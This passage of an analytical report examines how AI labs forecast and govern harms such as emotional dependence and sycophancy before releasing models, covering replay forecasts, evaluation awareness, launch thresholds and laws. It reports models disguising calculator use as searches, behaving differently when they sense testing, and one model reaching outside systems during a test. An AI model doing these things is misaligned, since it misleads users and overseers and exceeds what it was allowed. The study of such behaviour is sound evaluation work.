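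The reviewers also noticed that Fable 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to users who made a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist if the user described this as an academic or historical exercise.

Many of the differences between the models are too small to distinguish from chance. If the published margins are ordinary 95% intervals, Fable 5.1's ±14 points corresponds to about 50 independent conversations. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, scored 54% without a prompt, while Fable 5 scored 58%. Anthropic ran both without their extra safeguards, so the 4-point gap is probably chance. A lab would need about 1,100 conversations with each model to reliably detect a rise from 54% to 60%. If Fable 5's perfect score on claude.ai comes from 50 conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high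 as about 6%.

Small declines can therefore go unnoticed and add up over several releases. In July 2026, Anthropic described Opus 5's user wellbeing results as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model's mental health results as comparable to Opus 5's. With margins like those in the table, each model could score a few points lower than the one before and still count as comparable.

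### What can outsiders check?

Readers can compare models within one system card because the lab has usually given them the same test, but comparisons between cards are unreliable. The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in OpenAI's October document and 0.688 in its November one. Its jailbreak results changed even more, from at least 0.926 in all four categories of a test based on StrongREJECT in October to 0.683 overall on another adaptation of StrongREJECT in November. The model was the same, so the prompts, the graders or the policies behind them must have changed.

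OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change, and Anthropic notes that older models' scores differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates. So Claude did not necessarily get worse between Opus 4.5, which scored 86% on the multi-turn suicide test in 2025, and Fable 5.1, which scored 60% in 2026. The right way to measure a trend is to rerun older models on the current tests, which both labs do for at least some models. OpenAI's improvement between August and October 2025 appears on both versions of its emotional reliance test, with failures falling by about 95% on each.

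Outsiders cannot rerun the hard prompts, because the prompts come from private conversations. They also cannot recalculate OpenAI's live results, which the company reports only in phrases such as "low statistical confidence". OpenAI could make those results checkable without revealing any conversation by publishing the number of turns it sampled and the number of bad replies it found for each model.

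Anthropic makes some of its work easier to repeat. It publishes its system prompts and has released Petri, a public version of its automated audit, which anyone can use to compare the sycophancy of available models.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the company found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If the model is more careful in tests, its scores will make it look safer than it is in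 ordinary use, and readers can't correct for that without knowing the size of the effect.

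## Does replaying real conversations with the new model give better forecasts?

Benchmarks made of hard conversations poorly predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. A lab with a popular assistant can take a random sample of ordinary conversations and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The OpenAI team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Team members Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll had also worked on the 2024 experiment in which training on thumbs-up ratings made models manipulative.

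### From an old conversation to a forecast

The lab first picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It cuts each conversation off after the chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply in place of the old one. For example, the new model might answer a user who spent an hour telling ChatGPT about a friend who no longer calls, and then asked, "Would you miss me?"

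An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed, and grader models count the kinds already on the list. If 20 of 200,000 replies encourage unhealthy attachment, the lab forecasts a rate of 10 per 100,000. In the fifth step, after the release, the lab runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the observed rate with the forecast.

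Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that users had with model Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore r(5.4 → 5.2). Once GPT-5.4 is in use, the lab can also compute r(5.4 → 5.4), which helps explain any errors in the forecast.

The graders look for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Two of them, emotional reliance and mental health, concern influence on users. A reply counts under mental health if it mirrors, reinforces or escalates delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Sycophancy has no category of its own. The graders count forbidden help but don't record how the user obtained it, so successful jailbreaks appear only indirectly.

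OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed information that could identify them. It left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and Temporary Chats. If someone switches to a Temporary Chat before confiding something painful, that conversation is missing from both the forecast and the result, so the measured rates may not hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

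### How accurate were the forecasts?

Misbehaviour rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so an error of five per 100,000 may be trivial or enormous. The researchers therefore use a ratio, the symmetric multiplicative error:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of half or double the actual rate scores 2. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

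In its best-known result, OpenAI compared how well replay and its hard prompts predicted whether the live rate would rise or fall, using the nine categories where both were available. Over three changes of model, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7.

Extremism accounts for much of that gap. No model failed any of the hard prompts on extremism, so these prompts could never predict a change, and Williams and colleagues counted this as a wrong prediction three times. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. When small changes are also included, replay was right in 17 of 24 cases and the hard prompts in 16. But extremist replies did become more common twice, and only replay gave any sign of it.

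Another baseline for replay is the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than this no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories and was no better overall. Across all three forecast releases, the logarithms of replay's predicted rates and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. A forecast can reach a high correlation without replay, though, because common faults tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

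Replay did better in categories whose rates changed more. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of about 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most when deciding whether to launch. However, a lab doesn't learn which rates changed a lot until after launch, so it cannot know when to trust replay over the old rates.

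The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later replayed that release and found that their audit would have caught it. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's live conversations. Their sample of about 700,000 was large enough to reveal anything that occurred in roughly 3 of every 100,000 replies, provided that the audit recognises any fault that appears at least ten times. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have given such an audit plenty of examples, but the audit would have needed to treat flattery as a fault.

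### The forecasts changed after the launch

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, along with the rules for scoring them. After the launch they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day. The team therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, but after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

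The team then found two errors that had both favoured replay. One had made the hard-prompt forecasts look worse than they were. The other was a typo in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The next table shows the number of categories in which replay gave the better forecast at each stage. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would give replay at least as large an average advantage.

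| Version of the forecasts | Better than assuming no change | Better than hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised on 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting both errors | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Williams and colleagues say the last result against hard prompts should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they made these changes traceable through the registration. Without it, readers would have seen only the final row.

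The March forecasts were also worse at predicting the direction of change. OpenAI printed them beside figures for GPT-5.2 in its GPT-5.4 system card, dated 5 March. Four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, and the card had the wrong direction for three of them. It showed hate and also sexual content involving minors becoming rarer, when both became more common, and help with violent wrongdoing becoming more common, when it became rarer. The April version got all four right. The result of 12 out of 13 is therefore a fair estimate of what an improved replay can do, but OpenAI did not have forecasts that accurate at the launch.

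### Emotional reliance and mental health

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the two categories that concern influence on users, using the April forecasts.

| | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, live | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4, live | 32.1 | 5.2 |
| Error of the forecast | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Error of assuming no change | 2.5 | 1.5 |

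In both categories, the replay forecast was below GPT-5.2's rate, but the live rate was above it. OpenAI forecast that 106 replies per million would encourage unhealthy attachment, and its graders found a rate of 321 per million. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have been more accurate in both categories.

The forecasts published at launch were even more optimistic. In the system card, OpenAI predicted that the rate for emotional reliance would fall from 16.2 to 9.6 per 100,000 and the rate for mental health from 5.4 to 2.7. GPT-5.4 had also improved on the dynamic tests with simulated users. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". It also expected live rates to be lower than the forecasts, because ChatGPT has safeguards besides the model's own training.

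Neither category is among the 13 cases behind OpenAI's best-known result, because that comparison needs scores on hard prompts and the GPT-5.4 system card has none for them. OpenAI also reports that replay predicted 84% of large changes correctly across all 20 categories, but does not say which ones it got wrong. The published rates show that replay did worse than the no-change forecast on 3 of the 11 large changes: calculator hacking, emotional reliance and mental health, although mental health only just reaches the threshold of 1.5.

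Williams and colleagues show the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts for these two categories only as bars in a chart, so readers cannot calculate the errors precisely. They give GPT-5.2's live rates as numbers only because those rates are the baseline for GPT-5.4.

The overall score hides the miss on emotional reliance because it gives more weight to common faults. It measures how surprising the live count K out of N replies would be if the forecast rate p were correct:

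loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

By this measure, the forecast for fabricated facts worsened replay's score, relative to assuming no change, about 29 times as much as the forecast for emotional reliance did, even though the fabricated facts forecast was off by a smaller factor, 2.5. A lab worried about emotional reliance therefore has to look at that category separately.

The rise in the rate of bad mental health replies could be due to chance. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. If each conversation supplied one graded reply, the two rates represent only about 7 and 36 bad replies, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. For emotional reliance, the counts would be about 25 and 225, and the difference between those rates is far too large to be chance.

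### Why did replay miss the rise?

Part of the error came from the replay itself. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the resulting rate, r(5.4 → 5.4), with the live rate. The model and the conversations are the same in both, so a faithful replay would give the same rate. Most of the largest errors came from the replay. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they hadn't generated replies through the same software as the live product, which they have since corrected.

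They calculate that with a perfect replay, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for emotional reliance was off by a factor of 3.0, so the imperfect replay must account for a factor of at least 1.2. Correcting for this would raise the forecast from 10.6 to about 12.8. That is roughly GPT-5.2's live rate, so the corrected forecast would have been for no change, still far below the actual rate of 32.1. The replay may have contributed more than this minimum to the error, but the paper shows each category's figure only as a bar in a chart, without a number.

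Changes in the conversations could account for the rest, up to a factor of 2.5. OpenAI took its GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January, and measured GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March. It found that rates also changed from week to week while the model stayed the same, and in the median category this variation was larger than the difference between one release and the next. Some of the variation came from users and some from OpenAI's changes to system prompts, but the researchers cannot separate the two. They now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

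OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, between the two periods. Some of the people most attached to an assistant then had to move to a newer model, which may have contributed to the rise. If they sent 1% of the messages to GPT-5.4, about 2% of the replies to them would have to encourage attachment to explain the whole rise. Nobody has published a test of this idea. Account histories would make it easy to check, but OpenAI had removed the link between conversations and accounts to protect users' privacy.

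Grader error is a less likely explanation. The graders make mistakes, and the rates are so low that a few can matter. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) traced GPT-5.5's poor score on hard prompts about hate to translation requests that broke no rule. But the same graders judged GPT-5.4's replies in both the replayed and the live conversations, so a grader that wrongly flagged the model's style would have raised both rates. Grader error could cause a gap only if the live conversations contained more material that the graders misjudge, such as romantic fiction.

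The remaining explanation matters most for dependence. Replay tests one reply at a time, and the old model has written all the earlier ones. Suppose the old model starts encouraging a user's attachment in 2 of every 100,000 replies, and each reply that encourages it is followed by another 80% of the time. In long conversations, its overall rate settles at 10 per 100,000, because 10 × 0.8 + 2 = 10. A new model that starts three times as often but continues at the same 80% rate will settle at 30. But a replay uses the old model's conversations, so the lab measures only 10 × 0.8 + 6 = 14.

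In this example, replay understates the rise but still shows one, whatever numbers are chosen. Such feedback could therefore explain a forecast that was too low, but not one that fell below the old model's rate. Something else must have contributed to a forecast that low, such as an unfaithful replay or a change in what users write. People who find a new model warmer may confide in it more and return more often, and replaying the messages they sent to the old model cannot show this.

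Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. They give no figures, so readers cannot tell whether this held for emotional reliance or only on average. A model has to play the user to simulate further turns, and in the study by Yan and colleagues, simulated users barely reacted to sycophancy. The experiments may have found no benefit because the simulated users did not adapt as people do.

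The published data are not enough to work out how much each cause contributed. Even a perfect r(5.4 → 5.4) would only separate replay errors from changes in the conversations, and those changes might come from new users, new system prompts or GPT-5.4's own earlier replies. A randomised trial could isolate the model's effect. If OpenAI had kept a random group of users on GPT-5.2 in March, it would have needed about 92,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 12.6 and 32.1, and somewhat more replies if the bad ones came in clusters.

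### Later forecasts

In April 2026, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 and called the method "still experimental". It had compared replays of GPT-5.4 with the live rates and found its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, handles such biases better. It compares one replay with another instead of comparing a replay with live results:

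predicted change = r(5.6 → 5.5) / r(5.5 → 5.5)

If the replay misses half the bad replies from each model, the ratio of their rates is still correct. OpenAI had already judged the direction of the 13 large changes this way. It also found that its replay of GPT-5.5 had a median error of only 1.2 against the live rates. This suggests that OpenAI has fixed much of the problem that affected the GPT-5.4 forecasts, although the replay still covers only a single reply.

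In the card, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, will give about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health than GPT-5.5, down from roughly 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if it was less than 10% likely to arise by chance, and did not adjust for testing many categories. If ten categories were tested and none had really changed, on average one would still appear significant.

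A rate of 0.03% is 30 per 100,000, about six times the live rate for GPT-5.4. Mental health replies could have become much worse with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had also changed its replay significantly, and it wrote that this kept it from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts. It promised to prioritize such checks in future system cards. A lab that keeps improving its method has to keep a copy of the old version, or it won't be able to check its earlier forecasts.

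### Can a model tell that it is being replayed?

A replayed conversation should be harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented scenario. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in three ways for GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked it whether each was a test or ordinary use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for safety and, separately, for any thoughts about how someone might monitor or grade it.

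| Conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about monitoring or grading |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on a task | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.9% | 0.8% |
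| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.5% | 16.9% |

Explicit statements about being tested for safety appeared in 26.8% of the scheming tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. The model that sorted the transcripts mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When it wrongly labeled a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

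In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests that models start to suspect they are being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens more in real use. This may explain the small differences between real and replayed conversations.

This is a strong argument for replaying real conversations rather than inventing scenarios, especially for finding faults that a model might hide. It is a weaker argument against the tests that labs use for emotional reliance, because the comparison included no simulated lonely user and no hard prompts from real conversations. OpenAI points out that many of its standard tests also use real conversations and do not have the problem of evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness also can't easily explain the missed rise in GPT-5.4, unless that model was much better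 than GPT-5.2 at recognising a replay.

### A version for outsiders

Only the lab has its users' conversations, so outside researchers cannot repeat any of these forecasts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to let them publish the chats. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with rates in live use.

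WildChat conversations gave better forecasts than their age would suggest. In the main paper, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 for WildChat across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in live use, although the original conversations predate the model by years.

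Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either, which makes it harder to tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. Forecasts of emotional reliance should be less affected, because OpenAI's graders judge it from the reply.

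Dependence is still hard to study with WildChat. About 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also confide less. Sample size is another limit, because at GPT-5.4's live rate for mental health, 100,000 replies would contain only about five bad ones, and the actual count could easily be two or ten by chance.

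Outsiders can use the same conversations to compare companies, which no lab can do with its private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four labs and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Anthropic's Petri audit, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may just be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

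## What happens to a forecast when a launch is decided?

A forecast prevents harm only if some result would make the lab delay or change the release. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the model encouraged unhealthy attachment more than three times as often as the company had forecast. An accurate forecast might still have changed nothing unless OpenAI had decided beforehand what rate was too high. Without such a limit, a lab that wants to launch can call almost any number acceptable. Labs have written limits for a few dangers, mainly weapons and cyberattacks, but seldom for influence on users.

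### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's policy on severe dangers from new models is called the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, OpenAI tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It graded each from low to critical, and could release a model only if every grade was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. A model would have reached the critical grade for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

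The second version, dated 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

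Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond too, but argued that OpenAI must still do its part.

OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion fails. Whether persuasion is severe enough depends on whether harms to individual users are added together. If an assistant gravely injured five in every million users a year, a billion users would suffer 5,000 injuries, which exceeds OpenAI's threshold even though no single event would look catastrophic. The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy is a better reason to leave persuasion out, because a lab can withdraw a model that misleads people, although withdrawal does not help anyone who has already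 died or lost their savings.

Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began releasing nine days later. OpenAI's persuasion tests measured how well a model could change people's minds, but the April update did harm by agreeing with them.

### A promise to block launches

After withdrawing that update, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release.

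This promise covers far more than the Preparedness Framework, because a problem does not have to injure thousands of people to count. It is also much vaguer, since OpenAI did not say what figure would block a launch or who would decide. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

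Outsiders can't easily tell whether the promise has ever stopped a launch. A version that fails never becomes public, and a delay may look like ordinary scheduling. A worse score does not automatically block a release, since OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 after reporting a possible decline on emotional reliance. That may have been reasonable because the change was small and uncertain. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the benchmarks it used to decide on releases or arranged for anyone to verify its corrections independently. OpenAI has since published many more scores, as well as forecasts, but to check whether it kept its promise, readers also need to know what score would block a launch.

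A written threshold can require stronger safeguards before release, as OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity shows. In August 2026, the company had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the critical level for cyberattacks, and one of its unreleased models had gained access to outside systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and therefore needed stronger safeguards for release. The 2025 framework has no comparable threshold for models that make users dependent.

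### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines the company's "critical capability levels" as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and additional severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls this level exploratory and may change it substantially.

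The threshold covers misuse, where someone deliberately uses the model to manipulate people. It therefore excludes an assistant that gradually makes lonely users dependent without anyone intending it, however many people this affects.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. When a model crosses one, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. The company can still launch a model that reaches the critical level, but it must first develop and test safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept that argument before the model's external release, although a small group of trusted testers may get the model earlier.

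When making that decision, the company may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. One lab's careless release can therefore make it easier for another to launch. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision, but OpenAI must announce any such relaxation and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes parts of the latest version of DeepMind's framework but criticises it for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

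Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 after concluding that it had not reached the manipulation threshold. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, dispute how Google interpreted its evidence. Google had found that the model used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessors, but it "did not see evidence that this increase translates into greater manipulative efficacy". In the same report, the odds that people changed their beliefs had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide for the difference to be statistically significant.

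Suppose an old model reverses the beliefs of 10% of people and a new one 18%, which also roughly doubles the odds. A test with 100 people per model would find a significant difference only about 37% of the time, and the lab would need nearly 300 per model to raise that to 80%. If the lab allows a launch whenever it finds no significant difference, a smaller study makes approval more likely. A safer rule would require a study large enough to rule out an increase that the lab considers unacceptable. Kowal and colleagues don't show that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the threshold, since a model can be twice as persuasive as its predecessor and still fall short of it.

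They also tested whether models would try to persuade users of clearly harmful ideas, such as support for violence or human trafficking. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro did so in about 90% of cases on its low reasoning setting and 25% on its high one, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 35%. A model can stay below a threshold for how well it persuades and still be far too willing to try persuading users of harmful ideas, which Google's manipulation experiments were not designed to detect. King writes that the company tests its safeguards on such topics separately.

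Google DeepMind now gives harmful manipulation more space. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter of about 15 pages on it, including a section on independent external testing. The report's later chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but none on manipulation.

### Changing a release without a threshold

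Anthropic's equivalent policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version set thresholds for weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but none for manipulation or dependence. In a footnote, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood to include. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cyberattacks, among the capabilities the company assesses under its own framework.

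Anthropic has nevertheless changed releases because of what its tests predicted. With Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for example, it changed the claude.ai system prompt to correct faults the tests had found. A lab can make a correction like this in days, so it is much more likely to act on a forecast when this is all the fix takes than when the fix takes months of retraining.

### What the law requires before release

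The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal launch rule for manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must always assess four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

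Before releasing such a model in the EU, a signatory must evaluate these risks and judge them acceptable. It must also report its assessment to the European Commission's AI Office. The code requires each company to define its own levels of acceptable risk. Under the Act, the Commission can fine providers of these models from August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed, so OpenAI must assess a danger for its EU releases that it removed from its own framework.

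It is less clear whether dependence counts. A companion app that pleads with users not to leave influences them on purpose, but mostly to keep them as customers, and the code's definition seems aimed at propaganda and fraud. Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four listed, so a company could include dependence among those. The AI Act separately bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban also covers smaller products, but it does not prescribe a test for manipulation before launch.

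California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing replies that encourage suicide, and must tell users they are talking to an AI if users might reasonably think otherwise. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. None of these provisions requires an operator to forecast how a new model will affect users.

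From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress, the model recognises distress better, or the product has grown. It would be much more useful alongside the number of users and conversations.

Another California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report on new frontier models when they release them. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so more than 50 deaths spread across separate conversations would not qualify.

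In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. A provider would have to carry out a security assessment when it launched such a service, and again when the service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Providers would be barred from designing a service to replace social contact or make users dependent. They would also have to watch for signs of dependence and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Repeating the assessment is sensible, because problems that nobody could have measured at launch can show up once a service has a million users.

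### Delay or staged release?

The number of users is the main argument for delay. If a lab launches without ruling out a rare but serious harm, it will learn about that harm from the people injured, few of whom will know they are part of a test. OpenAI's pause over cybersecurity also shows that a leading lab can wait when it takes a danger seriously.

Those who prefer staged release reply that a lab does not learn more just by waiting. Trials with people are usually too small to detect rare harms, so a lab that delays its launch to run one may learn nothing about those harms. Delay also keeps the old model in use, and it may be worse than the new one. For example, each extra week of testing before OpenAI's October 2025 update would have left users for another week with a version that handled sensitive conversations worse.

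In a staged release, the lab gives the model to a small share of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. How much this helps depends on how the lab discovers the harm. Suppose an assistant has a billion users, and a new model seriously harms one in 10 million of the people who use it each week. Suppose also that the lab needs 50 cases to recognise the problem, then two weeks to investigate and withdraw the model.

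| Share of users with the new model | Cases per week | Weeks until 50 cases | Further cases before withdrawal | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 250 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 70 |
| 1% | 1 | 50 | 2 | 52 |

The lab needs to see 50 cases however small the stage is, so a smaller stage reduces only the harm done while the lab is reacting. Releasing to 10% of users avoids most of that harm and takes five weeks. A 1% stage would take almost a year, and the lab would probably have replaced the model by then. These figures assume that somebody is following users closely enough to find the cases; otherwise, a staged release only postpones the full one.

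A lab can replay old conversations through the model and count its bad replies, which are far more common than injuries. This lets the lab measure risk without exposing users or waiting for someone to be hurt. Delay is easiest to justify when such a test shows an increase in a behaviour that experiments have linked to harm, because the lab knows what to fix and can check whether the fix worked. Staged release is better suited to effects that no available test can show, such as changes in how often people return or what they confide.

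Staged release is riskier for dependence than for flattery, though, because the longer a stage lasts, the more people may become attached to a model that the lab might have to withdraw. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering update quickly, but its removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 distressed users who had become attached to the model.

Choosing who gets access first is also harder. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Google gave a new model to cybersecurity defenders before anyone else. These defenders know the danger and benefit from early access. No similar group exists for an assistant that might make people dependent. Volunteers for an alpha test are likely to be enthusiasts, and a random sample will include people in crisis. A lab could protect people who have recently shown signs of distress by excluding them from the first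 stage, but when it later released the model to them, it would know less about its effects on them than on other users.
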